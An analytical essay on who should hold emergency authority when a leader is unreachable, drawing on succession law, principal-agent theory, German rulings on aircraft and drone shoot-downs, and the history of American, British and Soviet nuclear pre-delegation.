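Britain has no statute on who takes over from a prime minister. When Boris Johnson went into intensive care with Covid on 6 April 2020, Dominic Raab, the foreign secretary, stood in for him. Johnson had previously told Raab he would rely on him in such a case, but Raab told the Covid inquiry that officials gave him "five minutes' notice", just after he had finished a press conference, according to HuffPost UK's *Dominic Raab Had Five Minutes Notice He Was Taking Over*.

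This was faster than either American transfer, because nobody had to sign anything or establish that Johnson was legally unable to serve. But Raab's powers rested on convention and his colleagues' cooperation. Downing Street said that he could not appoint or dismiss ministers, and that the cabinet would take the important decisions together. That worked well enough in a pandemic, when the cabinet could usually take a day or two to decide. It would have worked less well in an emergency lasting minutes, except for nuclear retaliation, for which Britain has letters of last resort. The BBC reported that Raab maintained at the inquiry that the government had made "the best decisions" on the information it had.

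The inquiry recommended in November 2025 that Britain's governments make formal arrangements to cover for their leaders in an emergency. The UK Government (2026) accepted this in a single sentence. It promised that the prime minister would make the arrangements but did not describe them.

Britain has a simpler solution for most other ministers. Many British statutes give a power to "the Secretary of State", which legally means any secretary of state. If such a statute covered the hospital case, the duty officer could lawfully take the request to the defence secretary or the transport secretary without any transfer of power.

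### Accountable, but not necessarily informed

The best reason to prefer succession is that it keeps grave decisions with people who answer to voters or a legislature. A Speaker has won an election and a cabinet secretary has won Senate confirmation, while a duty officer is unelected. Succession also preserves civilian control of the military, the third demand in Feaver and Geers' trilemma, because everyone in the presidential line holds civilian office. And a government needs a line of succession anyway, so improving it adds no new power that someone could abuse.

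Transferring authority can be quick, so speed is a weaker objection to succession than it first appears. The Pentagon did it in under half an hour and Britain in five minutes. In 1981 officials spent hours deciding whether to transfer power at all, and in 2024 they took hours to recognize that Austin was unable to work. Both delays came from people's reluctance to declare a leader unfit. A trigger based on lost contact is therefore better than one based on health, because an aide can report that the secretary has not answered for ten minutes without judging his fitness.

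Rival claims are a more serious problem, because the people who carry out an order must know whose order to obey. The 1947 act can itself create such a conflict. If a cabinet secretary is acting as president and a Speaker becomes available, the Speaker can take over, perhaps in the middle of the crisis. The legal scholars Akhil Reed Amar and Vikram David Amar argued in 1995 that the Constitution does not allow members of Congress in the line at all, which would give the secretary a reason to refuse. Austin's case involved no dispute, but it could have caused confusion. On 4 January he let his staff know that he wanted contact with nobody except the president. Had Biden telephoned him with an urgent question, he would have reached Austin after Austin's powers had passed to Hicks. A pre-delegation avoids some of this, because the leader keeps the office and the official gets one narrow power,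 but the leader may still regain contact partway through and disagree.

Succession also does not guarantee that the person deciding knows about the emergency. Raab had been attending the pandemic meetings, but a transport secretary whom the duty officer wakes at 3:10 a.m. may never have heard of an update server, and will decide largely on the officer's word. The officer then in effect makes the decision, although it is formally the minister's. Involving the minister adds little expertise, but it does provide a check on the officer's judgement, because a second person has to hear the reasons, can challenge them, and will have to defend the decision in parliament.

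In the hospital case, the simplest remedy is probably a rota that puts one minister on call each night, with the legal power to act, a working phone and some training in the emergencies they might face. If it took ten minutes to wake the minister and ten to explain, the order would go out at about 3:30, three and a half hours sooner than waiting for the plane to land, and no official would need a new power. A government with such a rota needs pre-delegation only for emergencies in which twenty minutes is too long or the phones have failed.

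## Choosing who may hold the authority

When twenty minutes is too long to wait, someone other than the minister on call must hold the authority. In the hospital case, a government could choose a deputy minister, the head of the cybersecurity agency, the duty officer, or the company that hosts the update server.

Economists describe this as a choice between a principal, who has the right to make a decision, and an agent, who might make it instead. They usually advise giving more discretion to agents who share the principal's aims and know more than the principal does. In 2002, Wouter Dessein modelled the trade-off between using an agent's better knowledge and risking a decision that serves the agent's different aims.

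Suppose the right length for a shutdown depends on technical facts that the minister can't judge. A minister who always picks the average length will typically miss the right one by 5 hours (the standard deviation). The hosting company knows the right length but loses money while the server is down, so it always reconnects 3 hours too early. The duty officer also knows it but fears the blame for a second outbreak, and waits 1 hour too long. If the damage grows with the square of the error, the average loss is 25 for the minister, 9 for the company and 1 for the officer. In general, the principal should delegate when

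*b*² < σ²,

where *b* is the agent's bias and σ is the principal's uncertainty. So even the company would do better than the minister. But if it reconnected 6 hours early, its loss would be 36, and the minister should decide despite knowing nothing.

The model assumes that the agent knows the facts, but an official fifteen minutes into an emergency knows only some of them. It also assumes that bias is consistent and runs in one direction. This fits a cautious or greedy official fairly well, but not one who uses the power to take revenge.

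### The case for each holder

Giving the authority to a deputy minister would keep the decision with elected politicians, but a deputy would be no quicker to reach than the minister on call and probably no better informed. In a coalition, the two may belong to rival parties. Politicians may also have the most to gain from misusing the power, for example against a company that has embarrassed the government.

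The head of the agency needs less explanation. If waking either of them takes ten minutes, and the agency head understands the problem in two, the order goes out after twelve minutes instead of twenty. Eight minutes is a modest gain for taking the decision away from elected politicians, although a minister can dismiss an agency head and a parliamentary committee can question one. The agency head may also be too willing to act, because the public will blame the agency for an attack it failed to stop, while most of the harm from a needless shutdown falls on the server's customers.

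The duty officer is awake and has the logs, but may not know what else depends on the server, such as a water company's control system. If ten people share the night shifts, granting authority to "the duty officer" gives it to all ten, and the most nervous of them may use it far more readily than the rest.

The hosting company can act fastest, because its own engineers can disconnect the server without waiting for an order. It also knows its customers. But disconnecting the server would hurt the company, while leaving it running would mostly hurt the hospitals, so the company will tend to wait too long. Permission to act may change little, since it can probably already disconnect a dangerous customer. It may need a duty to act and protection from lawsuits.

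### What American and British law allow

Under a 1951 statute, 3 U.S.C. 301, the US president can delegate a legal function to the head of a department or agency, or to another official whose appointment requires Senate approval. The president must make the delegation in writing and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The president can attach conditions and revoke the delegation at any time, and remains responsible for what the official does. The statute does not apply if another law forbids the delegation or specifies who may receive the function.

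A president therefore can't use section 301 to empower a duty officer directly. President Eisenhower presumably did not rely on it for his secret nuclear instructions to commanders either, because it requires delegations to be published. Section 302 preserves any power to delegate that the president has apart from the statute, and the obvious source of such power is his position as commander-in-chief.

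Department heads have more room to delegate. When Congress gives a power to one of them, American courts presume that a subordinate may exercise it unless there is evidence that Congress wanted otherwise. The Supreme Court found such evidence in *United States v. Giordano* (1974), because Congress had allowed only the attorney general, or an assistant attorney general he specially designated, to approve applications for wiretaps. The attorney general's executive assistant had approved one in a drugs case, so the Court excluded the evidence from that wiretap.

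The presumption does not extend to outsiders. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court struck down a decision by the Federal Communications Commission to let state regulators settle part of a question that Congress had assigned to the commission, partly because delegating outside an agency blurs the lines of accountability. An American agency would probably need express authorisation from Congress to let a hosting company exercise the agency's shutdown power.

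British law starts from a more permissive rule. In 1942 an official at the Ministry of Works signed a letter requisitioning a food factory, and its owner, Carltona Ltd, objected that the minister had never considered the matter. The Court of Appeal held in 1943 that ministers have too many duties to perform them all personally, and that a suitable official's decision legally counts as the minister's own. A minister who leaves an important decision to someone too junior must answer for it in Parliament. Under this *Carltona* principle, a duty officer in the minister's own department might already be able to order the disconnection while the minister was over the Atlantic.

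Relying on this for a grave power would be unwise. In 1973 a junior minister made the order that detained Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, without trial. Adams was convicted of trying to escape. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions because the law had required the secretary of state to consider the detention personally. The judges relied on the wording of the law and the seriousness of the power. An engineer who receives an order at 3:25 a.m. cannot predict how a court will read the statute, so Parliament should state expressly who may hold the power.

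### Germany's judgments on hijacked airliners

German constitutional law provides the strongest legal argument against letting a single official decide. In January 2003 an armed man in a stolen light aircraft circled Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. It took about half an hour to establish that he was confused and acting alone, and he then landed safely. Partly in response, parliament passed the Aviation Security Act of 2005, which let the armed forces, as a last resort, shoot down an aircraft that someone intended to use to kill people.

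Only the defence minister, or a cabinet colleague standing in, could give that order. If the danger affected more than one German state, the whole federal government first had to approve the military deployment. If it couldn't decide in time, the defence minister had pre-delegated authority to approve the deployment after consulting the interior minister, but had to seek the government's decision afterwards.

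The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared the shoot-down power void, partly for a reason that applies whatever the rank of the person giving the order. Hijackers already treat the passengers, who cannot escape, as objects. If the state kills the passengers to save people on the ground, it also treats them as objects, which violates the constitution's guarantee of human dignity.

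The judges rejected every counterargument from the government's defenders. They called the idea that passengers consent by boarding an "entirely preposterous fiction". They held that a life has the same protection however little of it remains, so it did not matter that the passengers might be about to die anyway. They also rejected the claim that the passengers had become part of the weapon. Some lawyers argued that citizens may have to sacrifice themselves for the community, but the judges replied that the act did not deal with attacks aimed at destroying the state. The state must protect people on the ground, but only by constitutional means.

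The judges also doubted that anyone could know enough about the situation on board. A pilots' association told them that fighter crews can see little of what is happening inside a suspicious aircraft, and that the hijackers' aims usually remain speculation until the end. A cabin crew organisation added that errors easily arise as information passes from cabin to cockpit to ground, and that the situation may change within seconds.

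Giving the authority to someone more senior would not have cured these defects. But the judges did not object on these grounds to shooting down an unmanned aircraft, or one carrying only attackers, and in those cases it matters who decides. Article 35(3) of the constitution assigns military deployments in disasters affecting more than one state to "the Federal Government", meaning the chancellor and the ministers together. The 2005 act would usually have left the decision to one minister. The judges held that urgency could not justify this. In their view, the shortage of time showed that such action was generally impossible under the constitution's prescribed procedure.

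One of the court's two chambers later wanted to depart from parts of this ruling, so the Federal Constitutional Court (2012) considered the questions as a full court. It relaxed one restriction, allowing military weapons in catastrophes under narrow conditions, but it kept the requirement for a decision by the whole government. The justices reasoned as follows:

- The constitution's authors provided for urgent decisions by someone else in other articles, but not in this one.
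- Those who hold a constitutional power can't give it away as they please, and parliament can't reassign it.
- The defence minister's general command of the armed forces does not override a more specific rule.
- Effective protection is a purpose of the article, but it can't displace wording that politicians chose deliberately after long and bitter debate.

Justice Gaier dissented on the weapons but agreed on this point, so all fifteen justices held that the government must decide as a body. According to Gaier's opinion, West Germany began in 1949 without an army, and when parliament added emergency powers to the constitution in 1968, trade unions feared that a government would use soldiers against strikers. The rule was therefore meant mainly to prevent abuse.

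In a further order in March 2013, the judges struck down the defence minister's power to act in urgent cases but upheld the other provisions they reviewed (Federal Constitutional Court, *Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse*, 2013). The armed forces may still force an aircraft off course, make it land or fire warning shots, but the cabinet must first approve the deployment if the danger affects more than one state.

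### Can a cabinet decide in time?

The obvious criticism is that a cabinet can't meet quickly enough. An airliner flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers 200 kilometres in fifteen minutes. Ministers could vote by telephone, but under a 1994 ruling of the same court, every minister must be told of the proposal and have the chance to take part, enough of them must do so, and a majority must agree. A power that only the cabinet can use is therefore almost unusable in an emergency lasting minutes.

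The justices answered that the constitution's framers had accepted a gap in protection and that judges may not fill it. They did not claim that the procedure would be fast enough. Gaier pointed out that politicians had tried to amend the constitution after the 2006 judgment but had failed to find the necessary majority. The justices' answer seems right as law, but as a design, the rule achieves "never" by largely giving up on "always".

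The criticism matters less for hijacked airliners, because nobody may order the armed forces to shoot down innocent passengers. A faster cabinet decision could save time only on milder measures such as warning shots. The rule also doesn't prevent ministers from improvising. In 2007 Franz Josef Jung, then defence minister, said that he would order a shoot-down anyway if nothing else could protect people. An association of fighter crews advised pilots to refuse. The judges had left open how criminal law would treat someone who gave or obeyed such an order, so a pilot would have had to weigh the risk of prosecution during the flight.

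### Lowering the rank for drones

Drones carry no passengers, so the rank needed to authorize force against them is a practical question. The German federal government's 2025 bill, *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes*, responded to a rise in drone sightings over power plants and other critical sites since Russia invaded Ukraine. It let the armed forces use weapons or jammers against a drone to prevent a catastrophe. According to the bill's official reasons, this applies when someone apparently means to use the drone against people or a critical site and nothing else would stop it.

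The bill also allowed officials below the defence minister to make the decision. When a catastrophe threatened only one state, the minister previously had to decide personally, after consulting the interior minister. Now the defence ministry decides, which lets the minister delegate the decision within the ministry, and the ministry only has to inform the interior ministry. The government argued that this was constitutional because the article on single-state disasters does not specify who decides. Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026) reported that parliament passed the bill on 26 February with votes from the governing parties and the far-right AfD. The rule for larger disasters did not change, and changing it would have required a constitutional amendment.

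Who holds the authority now depends on how someone classifies the drone. If it is a foreign military drone, stopping it counts as national defence, which the Bundeswehr's *Rechtslage Inland* (2026) describes as the armed forces' main task, and the military can act under its own chain of command. If it threatens a catastrophe in one state, that state must ask for help and someone in the defence ministry decides. If it threatens a catastrophe in several states, the cabinet decides. If the danger is less than catastrophic, the police deal with it. A person watching a drone at night may not know who sent it or where it is going, so working out whose decision it is could easily use up the minutes that delegation saves.

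The Greens similarly complained that the bill left the authorities too much room to shift responsibility onto one another, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), a committee report. The Left party objected that the bill gave soldiers police work beyond what the constitution allows. The committee also proposed a resolution asking the government to examine whether operators of critical sites should be allowed to stop drones themselves, because the security services might not react quickly enough. The AfD supported this but warned of mistaken decisions by private companies, disputes over liability and uneven standards.

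A failed drone attack at Leipzig airport in the summer of 2026 revived the argument over whether the police or the military should handle drone defence. Volmer (2026), in *Muss die Bundeswehr die Drohnenabwehr übernehmen?*, quoted an expert who thought that drones steered through fibre-optic cables would overwhelm the police, if something else had not already done so. Groh (2026), in *Im Zweifel ist alles Verteidigung*, thinks the existing division of work is sound, provided that the police and the army rehearse together. Heinemann (2026), in *Verteidigung im Schattenkrieg*, regards the attacks as part of a Russian shadow war and doubts that they are only a police matter. If Heinemann is right, more of these decisions would fall to the military rather than to civilian officials, without any change to the law on who decides.

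### Four American powers and their holders

Several American laws and regulations set the lowest rank that may use an emergency power. They cover ordinary industries, and people have used some of them often enough to show whether the choice of rank works.

| Power | Lowest permitted holder | Trigger | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a food recall | Commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A reasonable probability that unsafe food will cause serious illness or death, after the company has declined to recall it | Chance of a hearing within two days of the order to stop distribution, before the recall order |
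| Withdrawing miners | A federal mine inspector | A danger that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure before anyone can remove it | An inspector lifts the order once the danger ends; the mine's operator has 30 days to challenge it before an independent commission |
| Departing from a reactor's licence conditions | A licensed senior operator | Immediate need to protect the public, with no adequate action under the licence immediately apparent | Report to the regulator within an hour, and a written one within 60 days |
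| Cutting off electricity customers | The control-room operator on shift | A risk of uncontrolled equipment failure or spreading blackouts | Investigation afterwards, with possible fines for breaking reliability standards |

The power to order food recalls has the most senior holder. Congress gave it to the FDA in 2011 and barred the health secretary from delegating it to anyone below the commissioner. A recall can ruin a company, and the evidence, mostly laboratory results and reports of illness, can be emailed to headquarters. Companies nearly always recall food voluntarily when the FDA asks, so the commissioner rarely has to decide. The agency issued its first mandatory recall order in April 2018, for supplements contaminated with salmonella.

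The same agency lets a lower-ranking official approve a smaller step. An FDA employee can order a company to hold suspect food where it is for up to 30 days, if the agency's local director or someone more senior approves. A company can survive a hold more easily than a national recall, although fresh fish would spoil.

A US mine inspector can order miners out of a dangerous area without anyone's approval. A senior official in Washington can't see a cracked roof or a build-up of gas, and the miners could die while the inspector describes it over the telephone. In 1975 a federal appeals court refused to overrule an inspector without evidence of an abuse of discretion, because inspectors have to act immediately. Congress gave the authority to a government employee rather than the mine's owner, presumably because the owner loses money whenever work stops. The weakness is that an inspector has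 to be at the mine. The law requires at least four full inspections of each underground mine a year, so on most days the owner has to decide whether to withdraw the miners.

At a nuclear power plant, the government trusts the company's own staff with this authority. A 1983 rule lets the company depart from its licence in an emergency, for example by using a safety system in a way the licence forbids, if a licensed senior operator approves first. The company must tell the regulator within an hour but need not wait for a reply. The senior operator has passed a government examination and is already at the plant. A reactor accident could destroy the company's investment, so its interests are closer to the public's than a mine owner's are when work has to stop.

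Electricity companies have more reason to hesitate. To protect the rest of the grid, an operator may have to cut off customers who did not cause the problem and will complain. On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio spread to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The two governments' joint task force found that, by about 3:46 p.m., the only step that might still have prevented it was cutting at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron. Nobody did so, and the uncontrolled spread began about twenty minutes later. The blackout cut off some 61,800 megawatts, about forty times the 1,500 megawatts that might have prevented it.

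The Ohio company's alarm software had failed that afternoon, and its operators did not understand how much trouble they were in until late, so lack of authority was not the main cause. But the task force thought that fear of the consequences could deter operators, and recommended protecting those who cut customers off under approved guidelines from lawsuits and retaliation. Reliability standards that became mandatory in 2007 gave grid operators clear authority to take whatever action was needed, and required them to cut off customers rather than risk an uncontrolled failure. Making action a duty is sensible when the person who holds the authority tends to wait.

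These examples suggest giving the power to the lowest-ranking person who can see both the evidence and most of the harm that a mistaken order would do. A mine inspector can see both from one tunnel. In the hospital case, the duty officer can tell from the logs that the update server is spreading destructive code, but probably can't tell whether disconnecting the whole hosting company would also stop an ambulance service. A government could therefore let the officer disconnect that one server for a few hours, require the agency head's approval for anything longer, and let only a minister disconnect the hosting company's whole network.

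## Writing the conditions: US nuclear instructions, 1957 to 1968

Whoever holds an emergency power needs written instructions on when to use it. The best-documented attempt to write them is the set of nuclear instructions President Eisenhower gave his senior commanders in the late 1950s. His officials argued over the wording for more than two years, and the US government has since released many of their drafts and meeting notes, with long passages blacked out.

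In February 1956 Eisenhower asked his National Security Council whether a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack would not use "every weapon at hand". *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) explains that the United States then had almost no early warning and no efficient way to send the president's nuclear orders to the forces. That April, Eisenhower gave air defence units advance permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory.

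### Two and a half years of drafting

On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a much broader authorisation. It also covered attacks from the sea, attacks on American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. Nobody could use it yet, because the Defense Department first had to write detailed instructions that Eisenhower and the State Department would accept.

At a meeting in June 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned that the instructions were bound to leak to allied governments, which might then restrict American nuclear weapons or even expel American forces. Eisenhower worried more about how far down the chain of command the authority would go. According to Burr, Eisenhower thought that giving it to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", but accepted that the need for speed might require more delegation.

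In *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, James Lay, the council's executive secretary, identified several weak points in the next draft. The draft let a commander assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese. Lay asked whether it might belong to a Middle Eastern country, a reasonable question while American marines were in Lebanon. The draft also let commanders defend themselves against every part of an attacking force, including parts inside Soviet territory. With long-range weapons, that could amount to retaliation. The 1957 text had required a foreign country's consent, but the draft required only respect for "applicable agreements or understandings, if any", so a commander apparently no longer needed consent if no agreement existed.

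Eisenhower was still uneasy when officials brought him a revised text on 19 December 1958. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, he asked whether a commander would suddenly decide that he must destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his force if an enemy submarine put two torpedoes into an American aircraft carrier. He also did not want anyone to treat an incident like the 1937 sinking of the *Panay*, an American gunboat, by Japanese aircraft in China as a major attack on the fleet. Donald Quarles, the deputy defense secretary, replied that the paper set out only principles and that the president would approve separate instructions for each commander. Eisenhower let the subject drop but kept the paper for further study.

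Eisenhower approved a version early in 1959, and officials kept revising it until May 1960. In November 1959 he told Thomas Gates, Quarles's successor, that he had written parts of it himself. He asked Gates to find a way to brief the commanders so that they would all understand it the same way. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, then prepared the separate instructions.

### Who could act, and against what

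The 1957 authorisation allowed delegation as far down as the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, but Eisenhower eventually gave the authority to the heads of a few large commands. These included the European and Atlantic commands and Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers. He did not want them to pass it to subordinates, such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe, without specific presidential approval, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that obtained many of the documents.

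By 1968, however, the instructions for four of the commanders explained how their "personal authority" would pass to someone else if they were unavailable (Burr, 2012, *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*).

A commander also had to know who could stand in for the president. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* allowed nuclear use only when there was clearly no time for a decision by the president "or other person empowered to act in his stead". In March 1964 that person was legally the Speaker of the House, because there was no vice president. But a military aide's notes of a White House briefing that month describe the power passing from the vice president directly to Robert McNamara, the defense secretary. A commander who reached both men might have received conflicting orders.

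McGeorge Bundy's *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, written for President Johnson in September 1964, gives the clearest summary of the other conditions. The instructions then in force were basically the same as Eisenhower's.

| Situation | Duty to contact the president first | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States from air or space | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
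| Imminent missile attack on the United States from the sea | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the United States that has already happened | Every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | Every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

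Commanders had the most freedom over the sea and in the upper atmosphere. Eisenhower believed, in Bundy's words, that a decision to use nuclear weapons was "a very much less serious matter" when they would hit only military forces. Feaver and Geers find the case for pre-delegation much stronger for air defence weapons, which have little time to work. These weapons would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada, so using them by mistake would have put less pressure on the Soviet Union to escalate. They made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal in 1961.

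The ban on hitting the Soviet Union in the fourth case was meant to stop a local battle, such as one over Berlin, from automatically becoming a world war. In December 1958 Eisenhower noticed that the ban did not cover China, and Quarles confirmed this. Eisenhower said that he might hit bases that threatened American forces but would not strike the city of Chungking "with big weapons". Gordon Gray, his national security adviser, assured him that commanders would use only enough force to remove the local threat.

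### Where the wording stayed loose

Eisenhower asked at the same meeting whether the instructions covered only nuclear attacks. Gray replied that they covered any attack that threatened to destroy American forces overseas. Burr points out that the European commander could therefore have started a nuclear war if the Soviet Union and its allies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks. Eisenhower had reservations about this, but it matched NATO's plans at the time, which called for the early use of nuclear weapons in a major European war.

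The drafters tried to exclude skirmishes. According to the National Security Archive (2001), the approved text ruled out a nuclear response to "minor" incidents and allowed one only if the enemy attacked "major" forces "with the evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective". This wording still doesn't settle Eisenhower's torpedo case. Two torpedoes would show an intention to disable the carrier, but the commander would have to guess whether the enemy meant to destroy the rest of the fleet.

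Another sentence required each commander to make sure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation". The aim is sound, but the sentence includes no method for telling good information from bad, and people who have been misinformed generally don't know it.

A tighter text that listed exact scenarios would have left a commander without authority in any attack the drafters had failed to imagine, and Eisenhower complained of an "infinite variety" of possible conditions. He relied on the briefing and on his trust in a handful of officers to fill the gaps. That trust was risky in at least one case. In 1957 Curtis LeMay, then head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack, he would hit them "before they take off the ground". None of the situations in Bundy's summary would have allowed a strike on Soviet airfields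 before an attack.

### Silence as evidence of an attack

Eisenhower insisted that a commander must know "in fact" that a nuclear attack on the United States had occurred before retaliating. But a commander at sea might have no way to find out. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* told him to identify every possible means of communication in advance and to try them all. He could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only if communication proved impossible.

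How strongly silence indicates an attack depends on how many independent links have failed. In an invented example, an attack that would silence Washington has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in any year, and the fleet's main link breaks down harmlessly once a year. A commander who took that link's silence as a sign of attack would be wrong about a thousand times for every time he was right. If he also had three backup links, each out of order a tenth of the time for unrelated reasons, all four would fall silent harmlessly about once in a thousand years. That is as often as the attack, so total silence would mean war only half the time. With two more such backups, it would mean war 99 per cent of the time.

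The order to try every communications link was therefore the most valuable safeguard in the instructions. But it works only if the links fail independently, which they did not always do. In November 1961, a fault at one relay station in Colorado cut Strategic Air Command off from its warning radars.

The authority was supposed to lapse once the president was reachable again, but Feaver and Geers doubt that control would have returned smoothly in a fast-moving crisis. The Atlantic commander had to warn his aircraft crews that headquarters might recall them before they reached their targets, so a president who was back in contact could have stopped some attacks. The ability to recall attacks became less useful from late 1960, when submarines began carrying Polaris missiles to sea, because nobody could recall a missile after launch.

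### Secrecy and the 1964 denial

Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. The arrangements stayed secret until the early 1980s, when the historian David Rosenberg mentioned them in print. The government took almost two more decades to release details.

The existence of the instructions nearly became public during the 1964 presidential election. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, had raised the subject of advance authority, and on 16 September Johnson said in a speech in Seattle that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons, although he had approved the updated instructions six months earlier. On 22 September Bundy advised him to acknowledge that instructions existed for "very specialized contingencies", because his Seattle statement was inaccurate and open "to the charge of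 deception". Bundy sent him the summary of the four situations the next day, but Johnson never corrected the statement.

Johnson could hardly have published the instructions, since an enemy who knew the exact conditions might have found a way round them. But Bundy's suggested statement would have revealed very little. Secrecy also kept the instructions from people who might have found mistakes in them. According to Burr, even people writing top secret studies of weaknesses in nuclear communications could not discuss the instructions freely.

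### What changed in 1968

Several insiders had doubts about pre-delegation. In January 1961 Bundy warned President Kennedy that a subordinate commander who could not reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy did not change the instructions. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) shows that McNamara turned against pre-delegation in January 1963, because a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that Johnson approve the updated instructions.

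The serious revision came on 14 October 1968, when Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor, proposed three changes to the instructions, by then code-named Furtherance. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968) show that if the United States came under attack and the president was dead or missing, the old instructions ordered a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one of them had attacked, or if the attack was small or accidental. Clifford wanted commanders to be able to make a limited response against one country. He also wanted them to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons, and he wanted two documents instead of one, the second being a guide to American nuclear agreements with foreign governments.

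"This was dangerous," said Walt Rostow, the national security adviser. The military chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

Bundy's summary four years earlier described permission to strike the Soviet Union but didn't mention China or any duty to launch everything. The surviving documents don't explain the difference. Most likely, the instructions authorised a "strategic attack" and left the details to the war plan, which at first treated the Soviet Union and China as one set of targets. If so, a president could have approved conditions that looked reasonable without seeing what attack they would trigger. A drafter should therefore check every document the grant relies on, and check again whenever one changes.

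### Coded locks and the end of the instructions

In June 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries. The people guarding such a weapon cannot set it off without the code. Feaver and Geers note that the locks conflict with pre-delegation. A commander with advance authority must already have the code, so the lock can stop only his subordinates.

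People who care most about being able to fire may also weaken a lock. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of the American command system, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had kept the launch code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force denies this. Submarine crews needed no outside code to launch until 1997, when the Defense Department finished fitting a coded device to their missiles.

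Presidents seem to have withdrawn the advance authority in stages. The government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of it in 1976, although Blair's research indicates that it continued in some form until at least the late 1980s. According to Knight-Boyle, the last formal grant apparently ended in 1992. That grant let the head of North American air defence use low-yield nuclear weapons after repeated attempts to contact civilian leaders. The National Security Archive dates the retirement of the last nuclear air defence weapons to 1986, so the permission may have remained in force for six years after the weapons were retired.

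The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported in 1998 that, according to some sources, parts of the policy still existed. The White House would not comment. In 2012, Burr thought that plans to keep successors alive might have replaced the policy. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning and communications had also reduced the benefits.

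### Britain's letters and the Soviet bunker

Soon after taking office, each British prime minister handwrites identical letters telling the captains of the four missile submarines what to do if an attack destroys the British government. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, the known options are to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use the captain's own judgement, or to put the submarine under an ally's command. The crews lock the letters in safes, and a captain opens one only after concluding that such an attack has happened. Hennessy says one of the checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The navy destroys the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

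The captain has as much discretion as Eisenhower's commanders had only if the letter tells him to use his own judgement. Otherwise he decides whether the conditions for acting have been met, but not how to respond. The weakness of the letters is that the prime minister writes them without knowing who will attack or why. Secrecy does less harm here than in the American case because everyone knows the letters exist, and an enemy has to allow for the possibility that they order retaliation. Prime ministers also name a minister to make the decision if the prime minister is dead. Denis Healey, who had that role in the 1960s, said decades later that he would not have retaliated.

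The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, better known as Dead Hand, which went on duty in 1985. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, said that nobody could launch until the leadership had switched it on in a crisis, sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and the links to the high command had failed. Duty officers in a deep bunker could then launch special rockets that would fly over the country and transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles. The journalist David Hoffman, in *The Dead Hand* (2009), found that Soviet leaders had considered and rejected a version without the officers, although Western writers often describe the system as fully automatic.

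Perimeter required evidence of explosions as well as a loss of communications, which makes it safer on this point than the Atlantic commander's instructions. Switching it on only in a crisis also shortened the time in which it could go wrong. But the officers in the bunker would have had very little information beyond the sensor readings, and it is hard to know whether they would have refused to launch.

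### Soviet commanders in Cuba

In October 1962 General Issa Pliyev commanded about 42,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, with almost 100 short-range nuclear warheads that Washington did not know about. American officers were preparing an invasion, so it mattered whether Pliyev could have used the warheads without asking Moscow.

General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the Soviet deployment to Cuba, told a conference in Havana in 1992 that General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander there, had permission to use short-range nuclear missiles against an invasion if he lost contact with Moscow. Gribkov said Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had given Pliyev this permission in person. A written order dated 8 September 1962 says the same, but Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, never signed it. The historian Mark Kramer argued that the authority therefore never took effect. Others think Khrushchev's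 spoken permission counted until Moscow withdrew it.

Historians agree more about what happened once the crisis began. On 22 October Moscow told Pliyev to prepare to resist an invasion without his nuclear weapons, and on 27 October it "categorically" confirmed that he could not use them without approval. The warheads are not known to have had coded locks, so the ban depended on the obedience of Pliyev and the officers who guarded them.

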